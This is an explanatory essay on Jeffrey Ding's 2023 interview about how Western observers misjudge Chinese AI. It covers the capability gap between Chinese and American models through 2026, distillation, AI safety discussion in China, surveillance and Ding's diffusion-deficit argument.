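# Jeffrey Ding's 2023 interview on how the West misjudges China's AI

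## What did Ding say Western observers get wrong?

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies shift power between countries. He began publishing on Chinese AI as a doctoral student at Oxford, and he writes ChinAI, a roughly weekly newsletter of his own translations from Chinese scholars and bloggers. In *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, a podcast that Wiblin and Harris published in 2020, he argued that people who want to follow Chinese AI should read what the Chinese write about it, just as a German who wanted to follow Silicon Valley would not rely only on *Der Spiegel*.

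In June 2023, the magazine Asterisk published *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview in which Ding discussed the mistakes he kept encountering. The American lab OpenAI had released ChatGPT about half a year earlier, and Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, had responded in March with its own chatbot, Ernie Bot.

Both chatbots run on large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Researchers compare such models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. OpenAI added a further stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make the answers more useful and less offensive. In RLHF, people rate sample answers, and developers train the model to give answers more like the ones rated higher. Some developers keep the finished model on their own servers and sell access, while others release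 an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) anyone can download, run and adapt.

### An inflated reputation

Ding mainly criticised Westerners for consistently overrating China's AI. He traced this to July 2017, when the Chinese government made AI a strategic priority and many observers "just assumed that meant China was a leader". The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July, as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) records. The plan called for a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, roughly ten times its size in 2017, and 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Prominent Americans called this a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into the space race.

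Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, made the best-known version of the claim in his *Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). "By 2020 they will have caught up," he said of China, and by 2025 they would be better. Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (2017) made the same claim in its headline and reported that Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, had thought of Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, published a month later, Allen called Chinese dominance "not only credible but likely" unless American policy changed massively.

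Ding's charge is a little unfair to Schmidt and Allen, neither of whom thought that China already led. Schmidt was summarising the Chinese government's targets. When a listener pressed him for his own forecast, he expected the American lead to last about five years, with the two countries then "at the same level, possibly". Allen wrote that China was still behind overall. Others evidently thought China was ahead, because two analysts of Chinese technology complained in New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* of "numerous unfounded reports" that it had passed the United States. Schmidt's five years ran out in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2023 Ding still judged that ChatGPT's leading Chinese competitor, Ernie Bot, fell short on many benchmarks.

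Western progress in AI had also alarmed people in China. Ding (2018) reported in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that two professors who advised on the 2017 plan also spoke of a Sputnik moment, which for them was the March 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Ding told Wiblin and Harris that Chinese strategists also thought they were late with a national plan, because the Obama White House had already published three papers on AI.

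That 2018 report, which Ding wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was his first long attack on the hype. Its AI Potential Index averaged his estimates of each country's share of the world total in hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only in data, which Ding measured by share of the world's mobile phone users, with 20 per cent to the United States' 5.5. In hardware, China trailed 5.8 to 46.2. Ding estimated that data would need over four times the weight of any other factor for the two countries' scores to be equal, though the figures in his table give about five times.

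Ding soon conceded that the number of phone users is a poor proxy for data. He told Wiblin and Harris that the index was a very rough first attempt, that colleagues had debated whether to release it at all, and that a count of phone users has no bearing on who will be ahead in self-driving cars. The 2018 ranking of the two countries is probably more reliable than the ratio between them. Ding also told Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, that people who cited China's lead in AI patents and papers left out how much more often foreign researchers cited the American ones.

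By 2023, Ding based his criticism of Western observers on the claims that Chinese language models trailed the leading American ones and that China is far weaker at spreading new technology through its economy than at producing it.

Ding's criticism of hype is separate from his argument against the idea of an AI race, though readers sometimes confuse the two. He has made the second argument mostly elsewhere. He wrote *Beyond the AI Arms Race* with Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner in 2018, and in the 2020 podcast he explained that he thinks the Cold War is a bad model because the superpowers could count each other's missiles, whereas AI changes logistics, communications and manufacturing at once and there is no stockpile to count.

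In the Asterisk interview, Ding also offers three smaller corrections about who makes Chinese AI policy, whether Chinese researchers think about ethics, and how freely the state can watch its citizens.

### Who directs Chinese AI?

In 2018, Ding had listed among four myths the common Western account of a single plan that the leadership hands down and everyone else carries out. Much of his evidence was that companies and local governments were already making plans before the State Council issued its own. Tianjin, for example, had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. Crucial parts of the national plan also came from older science programmes, and ministries, firms, university labs and provinces all pursued their own interests in the plan's name. Ding still gave the central government a role, describing its experiments with party committees and "special management shares" as ways to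 gain more influence over large technology companies.

Asked whether power had since moved to the centre, Ding gave a mixed answer, citing a recent reform of the Ministry of Science and Technology. The government gave the ministry a higher standing in setting the direction of science policy, which he linked to fears of losing foreign supplies. It also relieved the ministry of managing large research grants. China has long debated whether bureaucrats or scientists should control that money, and Ding thought the change could be read as a gain for the scientists. That reading needs more support, because moving grants out of the ministry helps scientists only if whoever takes over gives them a say, and Ding did not discuss who that was.

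His own research from the same spring only partly fits the decentralised picture. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) surveyed 26 Chinese models and found that the government played a much larger part than Western governments do, often bringing companies and universities together and paying for computing power. But this support came from several levels of government. Of the three state-sponsored labs the paper singled out, provincial-level governments backed two, Zhejiang Lab and Peng Cheng Lab, while the Beijing city authorities and the science ministry jointly sponsored the third, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

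That description is still fair in 2026. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that local governments offer AI firms office space, some computing power and, most valuable of all, access to city and provincial leaders. Those leaders are assessed on jobs, the tax base, innovation and social stability, so they have a motive to court AI firms whatever the national plan contains. Both central and local governments now want shares in start-ups, but firms with ambitions abroad often resist.

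Chinese labs' open-weight releases look like business decisions, though many in Washington see them as state strategy. Interconnected, a technology blog, reported after visits to eleven Chinese labs and institutes in spring 2026 that they disagreed about openness. Some saw no point in giving away a model of a trillion parameters or more, since nobody can run one on a local machine. Others supported open release almost as a matter of faith, and could afford to because a rich parent company funded them.

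Even so, the central government has grown more assertive. In July, lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that nobody had pressed them to close their models, but that same month Reuters and the Financial Times reported official plans to restrict exports of the most advanced ones. By 29 October, *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter on Chinese safety policy, had explained new export controls on AI and assured readers that they did not mean the end of open weights.

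### Do Chinese researchers discuss ethics and safety?

Ding and Xiao found that the papers or official announcements for 12 of the 26 Chinese models they studied discussed some issue of ethics or governance. As an example of the conventional view, they cited Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI, who remarked in 2021 that a paper on a new Chinese model did not discuss bias or ethics, and that this was typical of Chinese research organisations.

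Bias, misuse and environmental harm were the most common concerns. Inspur's Yuan 1.0 paper gives examples of the model tying women's social status to their fertility, and admits that a user can steer even an unbiased model into such statements. The WenLan 2.0 and M6-10T papers warn about fake news. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan paper describes a training method that would lower the model's carbon emissions. Some developers also took precautions. For two of the four models that outsiders could apply to use in January 2023, applicants had to state their background and purpose.

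Twelve out of 26 is a modest figure, and Ding and Xiao did not compare it with a Western sample. They also warned against taking passages about ethics at face value. But they needed the count only to refute the claim that Chinese labs ignored ethics altogether, and it is enough to do that.

However, Ding thought discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work, was less "robust and deep" in China than in the West. The exception he named was Zhou Zhihua, who leads one of China's top research teams, at Nanjing University. Zhou had argued in a China Computer Federation publication that researchers should not even touch "strong AI", a close equivalent of AGI.

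On this point the interview soon became outdated. By May 2024, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched a network that they describe as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Later that year, Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) found that a new standards roadmap reflected growing concern about people losing control of AI. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists this statement first. Ding has followed the shift in his newsletter, and in *ChinAI #351* he translated material on the safety evaluations that CAICT, a Chinese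 institute, was opening to companies in 2026.

Observers disagree about how deep this goes. Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, called Xi's words groundbreaking and described a maturing network in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tools for testing models while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for. But he saw little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to other companies' models before release. Graylin, at the same conference, heard that regulators still use "safety" to mean mostly information control, and that labs treat it as a compliance issue. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges the risk of losing control of AGI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) called key parts of the official view "fundamentally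 unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

In 2023 Ding cited a professor as evidence that people in China worried about AGI. Three years later, the best evidence comes from the head of state. The lack of discussion that Ding noticed has lasted longest inside the companies, where the people who train the models seem the least troubled. Few of the young researchers whom Interconnected met thought much about how their work might affect society, and they saw safety as something for the government to work out.

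### Surveillance and its opponents

Ding believed that Chinese researchers had picked up their concern with bias and fairness largely from Western organisations, but that concern with privacy had arisen within China. He gave Asterisk three examples of resistance. An investigative report had exposed the algorithms that set delivery drivers' time limits, and he considered the public reaction one of the most important and least noticed tipping points in Chinese attitudes to AI. Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua University professor whose work he has translated, had criticised facial recognition in the Beijing metro. People had also objected to the continued use of QR health codes, the pandemic passes on their phones, as COVID controls wound down. Ding called this an example of the surveillance state being curtailed.

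The examples are not equally strong. The drivers were complaining about companies, and as much about working conditions as about privacy. Lao spoke as an academic, and Ding noted that academics have more protection than most people when they say such things. The state made a concession only in the health code example, and it was dismantling its COVID controls anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the protest mattered.

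Ding said that when it comes to privacy, most Chinese people worry about someone emptying their bank account, and fewer see privacy as a civil right that restrains the government. He made a similar distinction to Vanian in 2019, between how companies handle personal data and what the state is allowed to know.

Ding had changed his mind about China's social credit system. In 2018 he wrote that the planned system would constantly monitor each citizen and rank their trustworthiness. By the 2020 podcast, he was citing researchers who had found that it consisted of low-tech blacklists and credit scores, with no machine learning, and who thought Westerners were projecting their own fears onto China.

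The kind of resistance Ding described has not obviously become a check on the state. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that officials increasingly write political requirements into the technical standards for generative AI. Limits on the use of personal data also look loose in places. One health company told Graylin that it has free access to data on roughly 300 million patients a year, including complete records. He knew of no similar arrangement in the United States or the European Union.

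## How far behind were Chinese models, and did the gap last?

Ding's figures on Chinese language models come from his April 2023 survey with Jenny Xiao of Columbia University. They chose 26 models from 2020 to 2022, mostly for their size and the computing power used to train them. For each model they recorded the developer, funding, data, hardware, benchmark results and terms of access. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese labs and followed debates on WeChat and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Ding and Xiao did not claim that the list was complete. It is also rather mixed, with image and video generators, a model from Microsoft Research Asia, and a small language model trained for a few minutes on a single chip.

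The survey also explains why Ding chose WuDao 2.0 as his example of hype. WuDao 2.0 was a family of separate models, including a language model, an image generator and M6, a joint project of Alibaba and Tsinghua University. When the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced it in the summer of 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, English-language reports called it the largest language model ever trained, and journalists described a single system that could both write text and fold proteins. The academy claimed record results on nine international benchmarks, but it published no paper that clearly set out the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so outsiders could hardly judge it.

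Even an accurate parameter count can mislead. Several of the largest Chinese models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each piece of text. Alibaba's M6-10T had 10 trillion parameters, about forty times as many as Yuan 1.0 from the server maker Inspur, but took less than a fiftieth as much computation to train.

### The lag behind GPT-3

The capability gap is the time between a leading American model and the first Chinese model that performs as well. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and the gap's length depends on what counts as matching it. The table gives training computation in petaFLOP/s-days, each of which is the work that a machine doing a quadrillion calculations a second completes in a day.

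| What had to match GPT-3 | First Chinese model to do so | Date | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (175 billion) | Huawei's PanGu-α (207 billion) | April 2021 | 11 |
| Training computation (3,650) | Inspur's Yuan 1.0 (4,095) | October 2021 | 17 |
| Benchmark performance | Ding named none | November 2021 to May 2022 | 18 to 24 |

PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3 but much less thoroughly trained. Huawei's team stopped training early, after 796 petaFLOP/s-days, or 22 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3. Ding and Xiao write that PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0 both appeared within a year of GPT-3, but their table dates Yuan 1.0 to October 2021, more than a year after GPT-3.

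The figure for benchmark performance comes from the Asterisk interview, in which the interviewer suggested that Chinese models were about a year behind. Ding agreed, then cited the survey for a lag of one and a half to two years. The survey does not include that calculation, and one of its results suggests a shorter lag. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of English comprehension, in July 2021, 14 months after GPT-3. This result does not refute Ding, because one benchmark is weak evidence of equal ability, but it would help to know which models and tests he had in mind.

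Ding and Xiao's survey was also less critical than the interview, judging the top Chinese models "not far behind" the best Western ones. Western observers could still have overrated them, but someone who read only the interview would probably think less of Chinese labs. By June 2023, GPT-3 was three years old and OpenAI had already released GPT-4, so a lag measured on GPT-3 was a poor guide to where China stood that summer.

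### The gap since 2023

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Every model to top the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Even the longest gap was shorter than the low end of Ding's range for GPT-3.

While Ding was warning against hype about China's AI in 2023 and 2024, some Westerners made the opposite mistake and dismissed China altogether. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a forum post, collects their predictions. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, had seen "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries", and another forum user thought China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete on AGI. The post deliberately selects failed predictions, so it cannot show how common such views were.

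Investors evidently had not expected much either. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first such model, o1, only the previous autumn. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) says DeepSeek's breakthrough "wiped $1 trillion off U.S. tech stocks". Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computation used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative, and it adds that many claims about R1's low cost were overstated. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* likewise found no strong evidence in DeepSeek's models that China uses computing power more efficiently.

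Chinese models did not steadily catch up after the shock. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025, just below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3 from April. The leading Chinese labs then stayed at about the same level, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scoring 145.1 in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 scoring 144.6 in December. Over the same months the best American score rose to 154.0, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The scores' margins of error, two or three points or more, are too small to explain a gap of nearly nine. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2025), also found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. However, it saw a growing number of Chinese companies at Kimi's level.

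In 2026 the reported gap depended heavily on who was measuring. Stanford's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May. In October the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. These percentages are differences in test scores and do not convert directly into months behind. They also shrink on easy tests, because two models that both score above 90 per cent cannot be far apart.

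When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the size of the gap depended heavily on the choice of tests. V4 looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but on CAISI's it resembled GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have prepared for. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

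To combine such results, CAISI uses a method from school testing. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and that the chance is one half when the two are equal. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the full set of results. V4 scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 more than twelve times V4's odds of solving a given task.

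By the summer the lag was down to six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about equal to GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and eleven days later it posted the weights online. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in a test of front-end coding, which is building what users see on a web page. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated the gap more carefully in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). K3 was about a month and a half behind the US frontier on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives much of its weight to office-style tasks and short coding problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on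 Epoch AI's index, which scaling01 had to estimate from early results.

Those figures are measured backwards from K3 to the date when American models were as good. The gap can also be measured forwards, as the time Chinese labs will need to match today's best American model. Extending the trend lines, scaling01 expected them to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, about eleven months after it appeared. Ding's figure for GPT-3 is also measured forwards, but with hindsight, so the fairest comparisons are the eight months Chinese labs took to match GPT-5 and the six they took to match GPT-5.2. On CAISI's tests, the gap has therefore fallen to less than half of what Ding estimated for GPT-3.

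K3 was weakest at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it never ran code of its choosing on the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. These tests were preliminary and covered only cyber skills. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that K3 was at least four months behind overall, and most likely six.

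The latest estimates disagree on whether the gap is shrinking or growing. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* took that figure from a Mozilla report in September. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, and blamed export controls, problems with Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation. These estimates may all understate the gap, because they measure it from the day an American company releases a model. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

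### Were Ding's explanations right?

In the interview, Ding gave several reasons for the lag. First, he thought OpenAI and DeepMind could experiment freely, while labs such as Alibaba's and Tencent's had to meet revenue targets, so the Chinese labs put people and time into something like GPT-3 only after others had shown that it worked.

DeepSeek's success fits Ding's view quite well, since a hedge fund's money gave it the freedom he thought Chinese labs lacked. Z.ai found similar freedom on the stock market. Its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, but investors valued it at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and at about $65 billion by July. Alibaba is the counterexample. It is the sort of company Ding had in mind, yet in July 2025 its Qwen3 outscored the latest version of DeepSeek's R1 on Epoch AI's index. Ding's claim that Chinese labs wait for a proven path holds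 up better. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and DeepSeek's R1 came after OpenAI's o1.

Ding also thought that Chinese labs lacked methods. He told Asterisk that the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was mainly InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to improve GPT-3 with RLHF, and that he had not seen a Chinese paper that used RLHF on a large language model. He added that his survey stopped at 2022 and that he might have missed something. But Baidu had already listed RLHF among Ernie Bot's techniques at its launch in March 2023, and Alibaba used it for its first Qwen chat models later that year. DeepSeek later invented GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average.

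Moonshot has changed the design of the models themselves. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, K3 has two new components that Moonshot had recently published, one to reduce the computation needed for long inputs and the other to let each layer of the network choose which earlier layers to draw on. Moonshot said that these and other improvements made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K3's predecessor. The weak point may also have moved away from post-training, the stage that shapes a model after it has learned from a mass of text, and the one InstructGPT belongs to. Mowshowitz thinks K3 is closer to the American models in post-training than in pre-training, the stage before it.

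Ding suspected that RLHF also took practical know-how that nobody could pick up from a paper. That is plausible, but such know-how seems to delay a capable lab by months rather than years. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months with little public information. Several labs did the same with reasoning models. Even a lab that understood a rival's method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

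The evidence gives less support to Ding's doubt that scale explains everything. R1 supports him, if DeepSeek really needed only a tenth of o1's computation. But the Moonshot model that came closest to the American ones was almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. Epoch AI concludes that computing power is the biggest factor in who can compete at the top, and notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese labs Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening.

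A shortage of computing power is probably the explanation for the lag that has held up best, although Ding did not offer it in the interview. The shortage was already visible in his own survey. Huawei had cut PanGu-α's training short, and Alibaba had planned to train a model called PLUG for 120 days but stopped after 35. Only 3 of the 26 project teams stated that they had not used Nvidia's chips.

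### How much did distillation help?

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, and in September 2026 the US authorities accused Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. A US official quoted in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

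Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. The documents show that the practice is widespread, but they don't show how much it contributed to the strongest Chinese models.

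Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much distillation helps. One of its cases is a set of Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's answers. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97.3, but only 62.1 on GPQA-Diamond, where R1 scored 71.5. The smallest version scored 33.8 on GPQA-Diamond. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computation a lab needs several times over, but not tenfold. A threefold saving would reduce a tenfold disadvantage in computation to roughly threefold. That would make distillation a large help, perhaps the largest single one, but Chinese labs would still have to do a good deal themselves, such as running their own reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

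K3's results can be read as evidence of copying from American models or of Chinese labs' own ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain its poor showing at hacking. This is plausible because American companies put safeguards on the public versions of their models, so a lab that copied from those versions would collect few working attacks. The newsletter mtslive's *America First* accepts that K3 borrows something from American models but argues that this cannot explain all its abilities, since Chinese labs invented several techniques that American labs now use. American companies also build directly on Chinese models. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that the coding company Cursor based its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

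scaling01 found that Chinese labs had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, despite having less computing power, and considered whether large-scale distillation had begun then. The timing is suggestive at best, since it is also easier to follow than to lead, and the analysis covered only the two fastest-improving Chinese labs.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the dispute over distillation matters because of what would happen if American companies slowed down. A lab that depended on distillation would soon run out of better models to learn from, while one that depended on its own research could keep going and overtake the American companies. So far there are only rough guesses at how much of K3's ability comes from each.

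## Why did Ding judge China by how widely it uses technology?

Ding thought that even if Chinese labs built models as good as the best American ones, China would gain little unless its factories, hospitals and offices used them. The gap between the two countries' best models was therefore not central to his case.

He therefore separates innovation capacity, which is a country's ability to produce new technology first, from diffusion capacity. The latter is its ability to spread new technology through its whole economy, wherever the technology came from. A country has a diffusion deficit when its diffusion capacity is much weaker than its innovation capacity. Ding made this argument about China in a 2024 journal article, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, and extended it to past industrial revolutions in a book that year, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

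In February 2023, Ding also made this argument to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He pointed out in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* that the commission's latest annual report used the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice.

### From use to growth

Ding is mainly interested in what makes countries richer over several decades. He told Schneider in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that much of China's growth so far has come from a large, young, cheap workforce and from people moving to the cities. Both advantages are fading, so further growth has to come mostly from productivity, which means getting more output from the same labour and capital.

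According to Ding, the largest productivity gains come from general-purpose technologies, which improve over time and have uses in most industries. Electricity is the standard example. In an old factory, one steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners gained little from electricity until they rearranged the factory to give each machine its own motor, and they also needed utilities to build central power stations. Every industry had to make its own changes of this kind, so general-purpose technologies often took four or five decades to have their full effect.

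The country that invents a technology usually has a head start in using it, and Ding accepts that the two capacities often go together. But a country can be strong in one and weak in the other, because adoption also depends on trade, technical education, and how easily ideas pass from laboratories to firms. Ding cites an estimate that 93 per cent of productivity growth in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, came from knowledge that originated abroad. A country can therefore prosper by using foreign inventions, though the estimate is less informative about the United States or China, since the OECD includes many small economies that would import most of their knowledge anyway.

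When a country's capacity to innovate differs from its capacity to spread innovations, counts of research spending, patents and papers mislead because they measure only the first. Ding cites a study in which research spending and patenting tracked later productivity less well than measures of how widely information about new products and processes had spread. Analysts keep using these counts partly because they are easy to get. Ding told Costigan in *U.S. May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess* that reliable figures on adoption take more work to find.

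Ding's argument is about whether a rising power can keep growing faster than its rivals. He told the commission that it applies less to military power, prestige or control of supply chains, where being first may deserve more weight. That is a large exception, because military power and supply chains are much of what worries Washington about Chinese AI. Ding also thinks diffusion matters to armies, since a force can be the first to field a new weapon but slow to equip most of its units with it.

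### Two earlier misjudgements

In the late 19th century, the best American science students went to Germany, which led in chemistry, but Americans were better at applying chemical engineering across a wide range of industries. Ding told Costigan that anyone who had judged the two countries by Nobel Prizes and research institutes would have underestimated the United States, which went on to become the leading economic power.

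The postwar Soviet Union is the opposite case. In an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding cites a comparison of countries in nine fields of technology, in which the Soviet Union ranked first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them throughout its economy. It looked strong by the usual measures. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national income on research than any other country, and Americans worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as they were.

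Some analysts did recognize at the time that Soviet technology lagged, because they looked at what industry was using. In the same essay, Ding quotes a 1969 CIA assessment that the average technology in use in Soviet industry did not match that of the United States or Western Europe in any major branch.

The cases show that a diffusion deficit can exist and matter. They are weaker evidence that it decides which powers rise, because Ding chose them knowing how each one turned out. Central planning also harmed the Soviet economy in many ways besides slowing the spread of new methods, so it is hard to say how much of the stagnation came from slow diffusion.

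### The test on the Global Innovation Index

To measure China's deficit, Ding used the Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, ranks countries on about 80 indicators. He sorted indicators from the 2020 edition into two groups, innovation and diffusion. The innovation group included the research spending of a country's top three companies and the quality of its top three universities, while the diffusion group included links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's ranks within each group.

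| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |
| China's distance behind the US | 1.9 | 20.3 | 18.4 |

China ranks nearly level with the United States on innovation but about 20 places behind it on diffusion. China's average rank falls 33.4 places between the two, but this overstates its particular problem because the American rank falls too. A country that averages about 12th on one set of measures has far more room to fall than to rise on another. Size probably also contributes, because a big country has more companies and universities from which to take the best three, but no such advantage on the many indicators that WIPO divides by population or GDP. Subtracting the American drop roughly allows for these effects and leaves China with a deficit of 18.4 places, which is still sizeable.

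Averaged ranks can show that a country's profile is lopsided but not by how much, because ranks don't measure the gaps between countries' scores. Where many countries have similar scores, a trivial difference can move a country ten places, and one or two very poor ranks can lower an otherwise respectable average.

The result also depends on which indicators go into which group. In WIPO's *China ranking in the Global Innovation Index 2024* (2024), China ranked 66th for access to information and communications technology and 33rd for its use, an average of 49.5. It ranked 8th for research collaboration between universities and industry and 4th for papers that public researchers wrote with industry, an average of 6. Both pairs measure things that Ding treats as diffusion, but the first pair alone would show a large deficit and the second almost none.

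China's high ranks for collaboration seem to conflict with what Ding told Costigan, that the Chinese government is a bottleneck between universities and companies and that the two rarely write AI papers together. He may still be right about AI, since WIPO's figure for joint papers covers research in general and its figure for collaboration comes from a survey question. WIPO also had no data for China on science and engineering graduates, knowledge-intensive employment or the share of firms that train their staff, which relate more directly to diffusion than much of what it does count.

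Later editions ranked China a little higher overall, at 14th in 2020 and 11th in 2024. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026) covers 139 economies, and Yicai Global's *China Retains 10th Spot in WIPO Ranking of World's Most Innovative Economies* (2026) reports that China ranked 10th and the United States third. These overall ranks combine the two capacities, so they cannot show whether the deficit has shrunk. WIPO also warns that changes in its data and methods affect comparisons between years, and it put China's true 2024 rank anywhere from 6th to 12th.

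Some of Ding's other evidence was old when he used it. He said in both his 2023 testimonies and the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay of September 2024 that China "ranks" 83rd on the International Telecommunication Union's index of access to and use of communications technology, 67 places behind the United States. That ranking dates from 2017. UN News' *All countries should benefit from fast-moving ICT revolution, urges UN agency* (2017) reported the American rank of 16th that November. By the time of the essay, the figure was nearly seven years old, which is a long time in Chinese telecoms. WIPO's ranks of 66th and 33rd are more recent, but they come from a different index, so they don't show that China rose from 83rd.

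### Why AI would spread like cloud computing

China had spread some technologies very fast, and Asterisk's interviewer asked why WeChat could take over everything while cloud computing and industrial robots faced deeper barriers. Ding answered that Chinese consumers had never had a well-established credit card system, so mobile payments didn't have to displace one. High-speed rail spread because the government spent heavily on it.

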